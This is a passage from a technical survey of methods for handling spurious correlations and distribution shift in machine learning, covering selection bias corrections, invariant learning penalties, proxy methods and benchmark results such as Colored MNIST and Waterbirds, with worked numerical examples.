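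In the first collector's data, the 3,600 photographs whose background matches the animal get a weight of 1/0.9 and the 400 others a weight of 10, so each group has a total weight of 4,000. The background then no longer predicts the animal, and ERM relies on the shape. The weighting reduces precision, because 400 photographs carry half of the total weight. The 4,000 photographs are equivalent to only 1,440 equally weighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) note in *Weighted Risk Invariance* that such weights often have a high maximum and a high variance, which increases the amount of data required.

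Reweighting fails if some kinds of example have no chance of entering the data. If the collector discards every cow on sand, the data contain no examples of cows on sand to weight more heavily.

Weighting also fails if the causes of selection are unrecorded. In the earlier example with a hidden factor that flips the label, if a collector keeps 90% of the unflipped examples and 10% of the flipped ones, both shapes have the same 70% chance of entering the data. Weights based on shape are then all equal, so shape still predicts the animal 96% of the time, instead of the 75% it would without selection. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, describe a more realistic case, where a university wants to predict scholarship amounts from test scores but has no record of the amounts for students who haven't declared a major. If these students receive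 different amounts from others with the same score, weighting by score can't correct the error.

### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman's selection model handles unrecorded causes by describing selection and outcome with two linked equations:

selection: d = x_s·γ + u, and we observe y only if d > 0
outcome: y = x_p·β + v

Here x_s are the features that affect selection and x_p those that affect the outcome. The noise terms u and v are normally distributed, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ. A positive ρ means that cases that enter the data against the odds also tend to have higher outcomes than their features suggest. Among the selected cases, the average outcome is

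x_p·β + ρσ·λ, with λ = φ(x_s·γ) / Φ(x_s·γ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left, which equals the share of such cases that enter the data. The ratio λ is the inverse Mills ratio, and ρσ is the covariance of the two noise terms. The table shows the bias for a covariance of 0.5.

| x_s·γ | Share selected | λ | Bias in the average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
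| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The bias distorts slopes as well as averages. Suppose a single feature x appears in both equations, with x_s·γ = x and a true outcome of x plus noise. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the average outcome in the selected data rises from 0.40 to 1.14, so the apparent slope is 0.74, while the true slope is 1.

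The correction first fits a probit regression to all cases, selected or not, to estimate γ and compute λ for each case. It then fits a least-squares regression to the selected cases with λ as an extra feature, whose coefficient estimates ρσ. The first step needs the features of the cases with missing outcomes, so the method can't be used if the collector kept only the selected photographs.

It also needs an exclusion restriction, meaning at least one variable that affects selection but not the outcome. In the scholarship example, this variable could be whether a student receives a reminder to declare a major, which the university sends to a random half of its students. Suppose that, at a given test score, the reminder raises the share of students with recorded amounts from 50% to 84%. The average recorded amount then falls by 0.26, although the reminder changes nobody's scholarship. Since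 λ falls by 0.51, dividing 0.26 by 0.51 recovers the covariance of 0.5.

Without such a variable, λ depends on the same features as the outcome, and it is close to a straight line over a wide range, falling by 0.85 between −2 and −1 and by 0.73 between −1 and 0. The regression can then hardly separate the effect of λ from the direct effect of the features, and the estimate depends on λ's slight curvature, which comes from assuming a normal distribution. Mai and Wu cite a simulation in which, without a valid exclusion restriction, ordinary least squares on the biased sample did better than Heckman-type methods.

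Their own method, Heckman-FA, searches for features to leave out of the outcome equation. It evaluates each choice by the fit on the selected cases and by whether the estimated ρ falls within a range the user considers plausible. But a good fit on selected cases doesn't show that a feature has no effect on the outcome, so leaving it out still relies on a causal assumption.

### Outcomes known only for tested patients

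Test results exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, model this with an unrecorded variable Z, such as how ill the patient looks:

risk score: r = x·β + Z
chance of a test: increases with α·r + x·δ

The number α measures how closely testing follows risk, and δ accounts for other influences on testing, such as screening policy or unequal access to care. With a continuous outcome and a normally distributed Z, the model can be equivalent to Heckman's.

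Without further assumptions, the untested patients could all be ill or all be healthy. Balachandar and colleagues therefore add two constraints based on medical knowledge. The prevalence constraint fixes the share of the whole population that has the disease. The expertise constraint sets some entries of δ to zero, on the assumption that doctors consider those features only as signs of risk. For example, a patient's height might affect cancer testing only through the risk of cancer. In simulations, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and closer to the true values.

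They applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The prevalence constraint set the overall rate at 2%, based on published cancer statistics. Together, these figures imply a rate of about 1% among the untested women.

Among the tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had a diagnosis, against 1.8% of the fifth with the lowest. Among untested women who attended a later visit, the corresponding rates in the follow-up period were 4.1% and 1.6%. This is the most direct evidence that the model works for untested women, although those who return may differ from those who don't.

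Without the prevalence constraint, the estimated risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts the medical evidence. Britain invites women for screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a test tend to be at unusually high risk. The constraint stops the model from attributing the same risk to younger women without a test. If the true rate among participants isn't 2%, however, the error mainly affects the predictions for untested women, because they have no test results to correct it.

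### When the invariant features themselves shift

A feature can keep the same relation to the label while its own distribution changes. In Wong and colleagues' example, hospitals have different shares of smokers, but smoking has the same relation to lung cancer in all of them. VREx penalises differences in average loss, so it can wrongly penalise the use of such a feature if some cases are harder to classify than others.

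Suppose an animal's shape indicates the right species in 90% of clear photographs and 60% of blurred ones. If 80% of the photographs at one site are clear but 20% at another, a predictor that uses shape alone is wrong on 16% of photographs at the first site and 34% at the second. VREx would penalise this predictor although it uses no spurious features.

Weighted risk invariance (WRI) weights each example by how common its invariant features are in the other environment, so that the two sites are compared on the same mix of cases. At the first site, clear photographs get a weight of 0.2 and blurred ones 0.8, and at the second site the weights are reversed. The weighted error is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08 at both sites, so the penalty is zero. Unlike weights based on a ratio of frequencies, these weights remain finite when a kind of example is missing from one environment,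 and examples of that kind are left out of the comparison.

Wong and colleagues prove that WRI removes every spurious feature in a linear regression model where each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple changes between environments. The proof requires more environments than spurious dimensions, and the reweighted environments must be in general position, which rules out degenerate cases. They prove that general position holds with probability 1 for ratio weights, but only conjecture it for other weights, including the ones they use in practice.

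The weights also depend on the invariant features, which the algorithm has not yet learned. It therefore alternates between training the predictor and estimating the distribution of the predictor's features in each environment. Wong and colleagues offer no guarantee that this converges.

WRI reached 75.1% accuracy on coloured digits where the chance of a flipped label varied from digit to digit, compared with 67.4% for VREx and 67.2% for IRM. When the frequencies of the digits also varied between environments, WRI stayed at 74.7%, while VREx fell to 58.2% and IRM to 61.3%. On five real image datasets, the averages were much closer, at 62.5% for WRI and 62.0% for ERM. All these tests used labelled data from the test environment to choose between models. A user facing an unknown environment wouldn't have that data.

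### Proxies for a hidden factor

If a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the label, and its distribution changes between environments, there may be no invariant predictor. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) study how to predict in this case using a proxy, an imperfect measurement of the hidden factor. Their example is a set of drone manufacturers whose quality nobody can observe directly but an expert can roughly assess.

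Suppose drones of a given design fly for 30 minutes if they are well made and 20 minutes if they are badly made. An inspector passes 80% of the well-made drones and 30% of the badly made ones. At one manufacturer, 70% of drones pass and the average flight time is 28 minutes, and at another the figures are 40% and 22 minutes. These two points determine a straight line:

average flight time = 14 + 20 × share that pass

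If 60% of drones pass at a third manufacturer, the line gives a flight time of 26 minutes. We don't need to measure any flight times there or know what share of the drones is well made. The general method replaces this line with a bridge function h(x, w) of the inputs x and the proxy w. Averaging h over the proxy values in an environment gives the prediction for that environment.

Earlier proxy methods required completeness, which for discrete variables means that the table of proxy probabilities for each hidden value is invertible. This fails if two hidden values give the same distribution of proxy readings. Rahiminasab and colleagues group such values into latent equivalence classes and require only that the source environments mix the classes in sufficiently different proportions. For almost every input, the table of class shares by environment must have rank equal to the number of classes,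 so there must be at least as many source environments as classes. In the drone example there are two classes, and two manufacturers with the same pass rate would not determine the line.

They prove that the predictor for the new environment is then unique under some further conditions. One of these, compatibility, can't be tested directly. It requires that the classes account for the differences in average outcome between environments. Suppose "badly made" covers both drones with worn motors, which fly for 25 minutes, and drones with weak batteries, which fly for 15, and the inspector can't tell them apart. If the first two manufacturers have equal numbers of each, the line is the same as before. But if every badly made drone at the third has a weak battery, the true average is 24 minutes, while the method still gives 26. A unique answer is therefore correct only if the mix within each class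 doesn't change in a way that affects the outcome.

Their algorithm also chooses which examples to obtain proxy readings for and uses a few labelled examples from the new environment. At the largest shift in a synthetic dataset with a continuous proxy, its mean squared error was 0.40, compared with 0.73 for a model trained only on those labelled examples and 1.09 for an earlier proxy method. At the smallest shift, the model trained only on the labelled examples did slightly better, with an error of 0.073 against 0.080. In a test with US census inputs, the corresponding errors at the largest shift were 0.132, 0.158 and 0.150. All five test datasets had artificial hidden factors, proxies and outcomes, so these results don't show how often real proxies meet the conditions.

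### Worst-case bounds

If the data and assumptions don't determine a unique answer, they may still limit how badly a predictor can do. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) compute such limits from source data and a causal diagram. The user marks which mechanisms might differ between each source environment and the target. The method then searches all causal models that fit the data and the diagram for the one where the predictor's error is largest. With discrete variables, an exact search gives a tight bound, meaning that some compatible environment attains it or comes arbitrarily close.

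In one example, a classifier has errors of 11% and 6% in two source environments. In the target environment, the label arises as it does in one source and the input arises as it does in the other. The classifier's computed worst-case error is 18%.

In another example, the label depends on ten recorded causes and one hidden factor. A variable W predicts the hidden factor almost perfectly in the source environments, but no better than chance in a possible target environment. In every environment, a variable Z copies the label 90% of the time and W otherwise.

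| Classifier uses | Error in first source | Error in second source | Error in one possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Z is the best choice because the mechanism that produces it is stable and limits the damage from W. A learner that kept only causes of the label would discard Z, which is an effect of it.

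For complex data, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks in place of exact models and search for the worst case by gradient ascent. If the search stops before it reaches the worst case, a predictor appears safer than it is. They report a worst-case error of 90% for the classifier that uses the causes and W. But the diagram allows W to change in any way, and if W became a report that is always wrong, the error would be 100%.

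On coloured digits with an arbitrary change in colour, they estimated worst-case errors of 95% for ERM, 65% for IRM and 90% for group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training group. They also trained a classifier by repeatedly finding its worst target environment, adding data from that environment, and minimising the largest error over the environments found so far. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because only their method had the causal diagram. If the diagram wrongly marks a changing mechanism as stable, the bound doesn't hold.

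### The case for keeping unstable features

A worst-case criterion gives up any feature whose relation to the label could reverse, even if it rarely does. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that this can be wasteful when some causes of the outcome are unrecorded, because an unstable feature may carry information about them. They illustrate this with a simple linear model:

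Y = H + C + noise
X = H − C + noise

H is an unrecorded cause of Y, C is a recorded cause, and X is a proxy for H. All the terms on the right are independent with variance 1. If the mean of H changes between environments, the relation between Y and C and the relation between Y and the pair (C, X) both change, so invariant learning has nothing to select.

The table gives the mean squared errors that follow from this model for two predictors fitted to unshifted data.

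| Change in the test environment | C only | C and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of H rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 8 in X | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 8 in H | 10.0 | 3.5 |

X helps unless its link to H weakens too much. The predictors with and without X are equally good when the noise in X has a variance of 3. Above that, the predictor without X is better.

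Zuo and Wang's method, EACS, is designed to use unlabelled inputs to identify which situation applies. It fits one predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled training data. It then uses the training environments to learn a rule that chooses between these predictors based on summaries of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations. In the table, extra noise in X would raise its variance. EACS needs a batch of inputs from the test environment and training environments in which the proxy sometimes becomes unreliable, since otherwise it can't learn when to drop X.

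One application was predicting hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather variables, with each day treated as an environment. EACS had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only features that pass a test of invariance, found none that passed and had an error of 47.4. However, a contextual predictor, which lets every coefficient vary with the summary of the day's weather, had a lower error than EACS, at 30.4. On census data from 51 US states and territories, EACS reduced the error in predicting income from 0.6165 to 0.6140, a small reduction relative to the variation between groups of states.

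Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, make a similar case for images. When an animal's shape is ambiguous, the background can help to identify it. They prove that adding such a feature lowers the expected loss if it carries information about the label that the invariant features don't. But this result compares the best predictors within one distribution, and the background also lowers the training loss of the ERM model that later fails. Whether the background helps in a new environment depends on whether the learner can find out how it relates to the label there.

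They build on Stable Feature Boosting, a method from 2023 that uses the predictions from invariant features as provisional labels for the test inputs. If the shape C and the background A are independent given the animal, then

log-odds(cow | C, A) = log-odds(cow | A) + ln [P(C | cow) / P(C | camel)]

The last term is the same in every environment, while the first has to be estimated anew. In the running example, the shape gives the right answer for 75% of cows and 75% of camels. If a fraction m of the grassy photographs in the test environment have a cow-like shape, the share that are really cows is

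(m + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1)

Among the photographs the first collector kept, m is 70%, so the formula gives 90%. In the discarded pile, m is 30% and the formula gives 10%. The learner can therefore discover, without any labels, that the relation between background and class has reversed. It can then classify 90% of the discarded photographs correctly, compared with 75% from the shape alone.

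Li and colleagues extend this to environments with different shares of each label. They also train a separate background predictor for each training environment and average the predictors, giving more weight to environments that more closely resemble the test image's background. This averaging can't by itself account for a reversal in the link between background and label. Grass suggests a cow in both collectors' photographs, so any average of their two predictors would also favour "cow" when the background is grass.

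Their theory requires that the hidden factors be independent given the label and the environment, and that the environments be numerous and varied enough to separate the two kinds of feature. They concede that these conditions are hard to check in real data. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, their method averaged 83.4%, against 81.2% for Stable Feature Boosting and 78.0% for ERM. It beat the best competing method by 1.9 points on PACS, but by only 0.3 on Office-Home and 0.2 on DomainNet, two other benchmarks with several image styles.

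### When the environment is misjudged

The last two rows of the table for Zuo and Wang's model have the same input distribution, because extra noise in H and extra noise in X both raise the variance of X by 8 and leave its covariance with C unchanged. Dropping X gives a lower error than keeping it in one case and a much higher error in the other. Zuo and Wang prove that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both cases, so the choice requires knowing which kind of change is possible. This limit also applies to the contextual predictor.

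Even when the inputs do differ, an environment unlike any in training can mislead the learner. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of the census inputs with a fixed one, the contextual predictor's average error rose from 0.61 to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska, where the error reached 24.1. Least squares had an error of 0.78 there and EACS 0.89. For the census data, EACS uses a single linear predictor instead of one for each set of features, and the summary can only shrink that predictor's coefficients, which limits the damage an unfamiliar summary can do.

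The photographs have the same ambiguity. Suppose a third collector ignores the species and keeps 70% of the photographs in which the background suits the apparent shape and 30% of the rest. Shape and background then agree in 70% of the kept photographs, as in the first collector's data, so the formula again gives the background an accuracy of 90%. Its true accuracy is 60%, because the collector's rule has made the background depend on the errors in the shape. A model that used the formula would predict from the background and score 60%, when the shape alone would give 75%. Labelling 20 photographs from the new environment would usually reveal the mistake, since the background would match the animal in about 12 of them, rather than the 18 expected from the formula.

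## Controlled experiments on images and synthetic data

When researchers build a dataset, they know which feature is spurious and how well the best invariant predictor can do. They can therefore tell whether a method has found the right feature, which they can seldom tell from accuracy on ordinary data. However, the result applies to real data only if selection and perturbation work the same way there.

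### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of this kind is Colored MNIST, from 2019, where the label records whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Arjovsky and colleagues flip a quarter of the labels, then choose a colour, red or green, that agrees with the resulting label 90% or 80% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The digit corresponds to the animal's shape in the photographs of cows and camels, and the colour to the background, with the same percentages as for the two collectors. The table gives the scores, calculated from these probabilities, of ideal predictors fitted to the pooled training data.

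| Predictor uses | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and digit | 85% | 10% | 1.38 |
| Colour only | 85% | 10% | 1.72 |
| Digit only | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

A predictor that ignores the image beats the ERM solution by 40 percentage points of accuracy in the test environment, so a method can improve greatly on ERM by discarding both the colour and the digit. Only a test accuracy between 50% and 75% shows that the method uses some information from the digit.

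### Similar correlations from different causes

In 2021, Federici and colleagues used their two variants of Colored MNIST, one with shifting digit frequencies and one with shifting label frequencies, to separate the choice of criterion from the difficulty of enforcing it. Within each environment, colour agrees with the label as often as in the original. In the pooled training data, it agrees 87.5% of the time in both variants and 85% in the original. The concept shift is also similar, at 0.238 nats in both variants and 0.219 nats in the original.

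They trained neural networks on the images with five published methods, gradually increasing the penalty weight λ, and compared each network's log loss with that of the exact solution for the same criterion. Any gap therefore comes from the method.

On the original dataset, most methods closely followed the exact results. The exception was VIB, which approximates the information bottleneck. Its objective does not determine whether it discards colour, digit or handwriting style first, so the outcome depends on the network's architecture.

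When the environments differed in their digits, DANN and CDANN behaved as expected from their criteria, but both criteria are wrong for that case. The two methods did no better than VIB, which doesn't use the environment labels. When the environments differed in their labels, CDANN had the right criterion but struggled to reach the solution because its training was unstable. IRM also fell short of what its criterion allows in the first variant.

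For DANN and CDANN, Federici and colleagues had to update the network that predicts the environment 64 times for each update of the representation, and fewer updates made the results worse and less stable. IRM and VREx needed batches of 4,096 images instead of 256, probably because their penalties depend on squared gradients and variances, which are noisy in small batches. But larger batches did not solve IRM's problem of very small gradients. A convolutional network gave results consistent with the simpler network's.

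### Colour and rotation together

Real data often shift in several ways at once. In 2022, Kaur and colleagues combined the colour shift with a rotation. They rotated the digits by 15° and 60° in the two training environments and by 90° in the test environment. Unlike colour, the angle carries no information about the label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for some of the 16 methods. IB-IRM adds an information bottleneck to IRM, MMD enforces independence, C-MMD enforces separation, and CACM takes its constraints from the causal structure.

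| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| IB-IRM | 49.9 | 61.4 | 49.3 |
| MMD | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
| C-MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

When only rotation shifted, all 16 methods scored between 60.6% and 62.5%. There was no spurious correlation to remove, and none of the penalties helped the network much with an unfamiliar angle. When only colour shifted, CACM came within five points of the 75% maximum, while IRM scored 50.0%, the same as a model that ignored the image would. When both shifted, CACM was the only method above 50%, but it scored eight points lower than it did on rotation alone.

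CACM received the colour of every training image, while the other methods received only the images and their environments. The result therefore shows the value of recording the spurious attribute and knowing how it relates to the label, as well as that of the algorithm. Kaur and colleagues tested this with synthetic data in which the other methods could use the attribute to define their environments. The best of them reached 75.0%, against 89.3% for CACM, so having the attribute values was not enough to match CACM.

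Tuning also affects these numbers. For each method, Kaur and colleagues tried 20 random settings, repeated the search three times, and chose the settings that did best on data from the test distribution. This helps explain why ERM reached 30.9% on colour, when the ideal ERM predictor would score 10%. Even with this tuning, IRM did much worse than the 66.4% that Lin and colleagues obtained on coloured digits. The search capped λ at 100 and used 64 images per environment at each step, which may have been too few because IRM needs large batches.

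### The cost of a wrong constraint

To compare constraints, Kaur and colleagues used small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. The lighting was correlated with the category at 0.9 in one training environment and 0.95 in the other, but uncorrelated with it in the test environment. In the table, every constraint makes the representation z independent of the lighting, but each holds different variables fixed.

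| Constraint on z | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent of lighting given the environment | 76.2% |
| Independent of lighting given the label | 79.7% |
| Independent of lighting given the label and the environment | 85.4% |

The environments contain different individual toys, so the core features vary between them and only the last constraint is correct for these data. On coloured digits, where both environments use the same kinds of digit, adding the environment raised accuracy only slightly, from 69.7% to 70.4%.

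Kaur and colleagues conclude that incorrect constraints hurt generalisation. In this table, however, all three incorrect constraints beat ERM, so they hurt only relative to the correct one. The results also depend on choosing the constraint's weight, λ, well. As λ increased, accuracy with an incorrect constraint that ignored the label fell below 40%, while accuracy with the correct constraint stayed about the same. A wrong constraint may therefore help at a low weight but sharply reduce accuracy at a high one, and choosing the weight requires data that resemble the test environment.

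In the composite training images of the Waterbirds dataset, from 2020, 95% of water birds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land. Methods are usually scored by their accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Kaur and colleagues used the background to define the environments, which made the comparison fairer by giving the other methods the same information as CACM.

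ERM scored 66.0% in the worst group, DANN 78.5% and CACM 84.5%. In theory, the constraint should hold the label fixed, and C-MMD, which does this, scored 77.0% against 68.1% for MMD. But CDANN, which also holds the label fixed, scored 69.9%, below DANN. Together with the instability that Federici and colleagues found in CDANN, this suggests that a method with the right criterion can be unstable enough to do worse than an easily trained method with the wrong one.

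A second version of Waterbirds adds weather that is unrelated to the type of bird. Kaur and colleagues darkened about half of the training images and added drizzle to every test image. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 37.0%. CACM scored 70.5%, and the next best method, Mixup, which trains on blends of images, scored 64.7%. CACM again had extra information, because it also received the weather labels.

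### An experiment with selected data

In the image tests so far, the designers set the colour, lighting or background of each example and discarded nothing. Kaur and colleagues' synthetic data include a case where a selection rule creates the spurious correlation. The core feature is a number between 0 and 1, and the true label, 0 to 3, says which quarter of that range the number lies in. They add 10% label noise. The attribute A takes values from 1 to 4, and an example with label y enters the data only if it satisfies one of two equations:

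A + y = 4, which applies with probability p
A − y = 1, which applies with probability 1 − p

The value of p is 0.9 in one training environment, 1.0 in the other and 0 in the test environment. A model that predicts the label as 4 − A therefore reaches about 95% accuracy across the training environments. In the test environment A equals y + 1, so this model predicts 3 − y, which never equals y, and its accuracy falls to zero. The attribute's relation to the label is also linear, which makes it easier for a network to learn than the core feature's relation to the label.

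Kaur and colleagues compared two constraints that make z independent of the attribute A, one given the environment alone and the other given both the environment and the label. The constraint that included the label worked better on these selected data and when the label caused the attribute. The constraint without the label worked better when a hidden factor caused both the label and the attribute. In each case, the correct constraint also gave a smaller difference between training and test accuracy. These results support the theory in a simple setting with a recorded attribute and one core feature. The training rules leave almost no examples that contradict the attribute, which makes the test harder than many realistic ones.

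### A spurious feature spread over the whole input

Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, used biased sampling to create a spurious feature that is harder for a person to identify than a colour or background. Their dataset, Mechanical MNIST, treats each image of a digit as a square sheet of material. Each of the 784 pixels is a small block whose stiffness ranges from 1 in the background to 100 in the brightest part of the digit. A computer simulation stretches the sheet in both directions, and the model must predict the resulting change in strain energy, the energy stored in the deformed material.

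Every block affects the energy, so no single input is spurious. The sampling rule instead uses V, the sum of all 784 stiffness values. After rescaling V and the energy y to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they sample each image with a probability proportional to

|r|^(−5 · |y − V|) if r is positive, or |r|^(−5 · |y + V|) if r is negative

With r = 15, an image whose y and V differ by half a standard deviation is about 870 times less likely to enter the data than one where they are equal. As a result, energy tends to rise with total stiffness across the sample. A negative r produces the opposite relation, and r = 1 gives every image the same chance of being selected.

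The first training environment has 9,800 images sampled with r = 15, and the second has 200 sampled with r = −2. The test environments use r = −5, −10 and 1. In the pooled training data, 98% of the images therefore come from the environment where total stiffness predicts energy well, and two of the test environments reverse that relation.

Yuan and colleagues also show that this selection is hard to notice. They summarised each image by its first principal component, the weighted sum of pixels that varies most across the training images. This component averaged −1 in the main training environment and 65 in the representative sample with r = 1, with a standard deviation above 210 in each. When plotted, the two distributions overlap almost entirely. A formal test on samples of this size would still detect the difference easily, but it would require the representative sample, which a user of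 biased data usually lacks.

The simulation computes the energy from the image without noise, so V, y and the chance of selection are all functions of the image. By the selection formula, the relation between the complete image and the energy is then the same in every environment, and a model that has learned the physics exactly faces no concept shift. Concept shift appears when a model relies on a summary such as V, as happened with the imperfect reading of an animal's shape. Better modelling could therefore remove the error here, whereas in Colored MNIST the best predictor on the training data relies on colour however good the model is.

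The paper's other experiments use perturbations. The training digits have maximum stiffnesses of 100 and 90, and the test digits are softer. The table gives the root mean squared error of a convolutional network. For comparison, the energies in the training data have a standard deviation of 46.

| Maximum stiffness of the test digits | ERM | VREx |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 35.8 | 7.9 |
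| 25 | 42.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 10.6 |

At stiffness 50 and above, the digit hardly deforms and the energy barely depends on its exact stiffness. At 25 and 10, the digit deforms too, which changes the relation between input and energy, but VREx still predicted well. These results are strong evidence because Yuan and colleagues chose the penalty weights using only validation images from the training environments. They would be less useful for choosing a method, since the best one varied. The lowest error came from VREx for this network, from IRM for a simpler network at stiffness 75 and 50, and from IGA, which aligns gradients across environments, for a convolutional network trained on letters instead of digits.

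### Over-invariance

A penalty that removes spurious features may also remove useful invariant ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this over-invariance. They define a model's features as over-invariant if the model uses only some of the invariant features, and these predict the label as well as the full set in training but not in the test environment. Suppose either the head or the legs are enough to identify every animal in the training photographs. A model that uses only the head is then as accurate in training as one that uses both, but it fails in an environment where bushes hide the heads.

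Wang and colleagues argue that penalties encourage models to use fewer features, because each additional feature could violate the invariance constraint. But a model trained by ERM could also learn to use only the head, and their definition would cover that case too. Showing that the penalty is the cause requires a comparison with ERM.

The synthetic test has eight invariant features, whose means are +10 for one label and −10 for the other, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 5. It measures how strongly a trained network responds to each group of features when all other inputs are zero. Networks trained with IRM and VREx use some invariant features much less than others. This is weak evidence of harm, because a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 identifies the label perfectly, while one with a standard deviation of 5 gives the wrong sign about 2% of the time, so a good classifier needn't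 rely on them equally. The main experiment also has no ERM network for comparison.

Their results on coloured digits are better evidence. They include a test on grey versions of the digits, which shows how much a model has learned about the digit because there is no colour to mislead it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Fishr is another gradient-based penalty.

| Method | Training | Coloured test | Grey test |
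|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.5 | 14.2 | 70.7 |
| IRM | 71.5 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| IRM with DivIL | 70.9 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| VREx | 72.1 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| VREx with DivIL | 72.7 | 67.5 | 69.3 |
| Fishr | 71.3 | 69.2 | 70.4 |
| Fishr with DivIL | 71.3 | 69.3 | 70.4 |

ERM has the highest accuracy on grey digits and the lowest on coloured ones. Its network learned the digit, but the colour outweighs the digit when both are present. IRM reduces the influence of the colour but scores four points lower than ERM on grey digits. This gap is consistent with over-invariance, although difficulties in training with the penalty could also cause it.

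Wang and colleagues' remedy, DivIL, adds a contrastive loss to the penalised objective. This loss is lower when the network gives two altered copies of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. It needs no labels, so it can preserve details that the penalty would suppress. DivIL also sets a fixed share of the features to zero in the contrastive loss to encourage variety.

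On coloured digits, DivIL's gains were small, from 0.1 to 1.1 points in the coloured test, where results varied by about a point between runs. On grey digits, IRM trailed ERM by four points, and DivIL recovered only 0.3 of them. The gains were larger on synthetic graphs, where a known subgraph determines the class and the rest of the graph is spurious. With the strongest spurious correlation and one type of network, DivIL raised accuracy from 59.6% to 66.9%, but the standard deviations were 4.6 and 6.6 points. Wang and colleagues observed that invariant methods often pick out only part of the true subgraph on such graphs, or only one true subgraph when there are several.

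### Why training can prefer the easier feature

In Colored MNIST, ERM relies on colour because colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does. A network may also rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature alone predicts every training label correctly. The training process then causes this reliance, since using the spurious feature does not improve accuracy on the training data.

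Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, study datasets in which a complex core feature always predicts the label and a simple spurious feature usually does. In one synthetic dataset, the label indicates whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The parity of a second, shorter string matches the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples, and is easier to learn because the network has to combine fewer bits. In their Double MNIST dataset, the left digit gives the label, and a brighter digit on the right matches it in 97.5% of training images.

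They find that a larger learning rate, the size of each training step, makes networks rely more on the core feature and improves accuracy when the spurious correlation is absent. This held for several architectures and across their synthetic, partly synthetic and natural datasets, including Waterbirds. The resulting networks are also easier to compress, meaning they keep more of their accuracy when some neurons are removed.

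Their explanation involves the few training examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong label. With a large learning rate, the network makes confident mistakes on these examples. Confidence could matter because, with two labels and the usual log loss, each example changes the model's log-odds in proportion to 1 minus the probability assigned to the correct label. Suppose the spurious feature is wrong in 2.5% of the training examples and the network relies on it entirely.

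| Confidence in the spurious feature | Pull of each matching example | Pull of each conflicting example | Conflicting examples' share of the total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.900 | 19% |
| 97.5% | 0.025 | 0.975 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.999 | 96% |

When the network is overconfident, the conflicting examples dominate its training even though they are rare. The spurious feature can't fit them, so the network has to use the core feature to reduce its loss. This calculation leaves out much of how deep networks learn, but it fits the role Barsbey and colleagues give to confident mistakes.

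By the same explanation, a large learning rate wouldn't help if selection had removed every conflicting example, because there would be no mistakes to learn from. It also wouldn't help in Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored MNIST, where the digit predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, so a network that fits the training data as well as possible still uses the colour.

### Choosing which examples to label

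Labels are often expensive, so in active learning an algorithm chooses which examples people label. This choice is also a selection rule, and it can remove or add bias. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the examples on which the current model is least confident.

In the first collector's 4,000 photographs, the background matches the animal 90% of the time. The model trained on them is 96% confident when background and shape agree and 75% confident when they disagree, so uncertainty sampling selects photographs where they disagree for labelling. If the unlabelled photographs come from the full population, where the background is random, the shape is right in three quarters of the selected photographs.

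Among the original photographs where the two features disagree, the background is right in 900 and the shape in 300. After 1,200 requested labels, each feature is right in 1,200 photographs overall, and further labels favour the shape. The model then gives the same answers as the shape and is 75% accurate. Random sampling would need about 2,400 labels to reach this point, because background and shape agree in half of the population's photographs.

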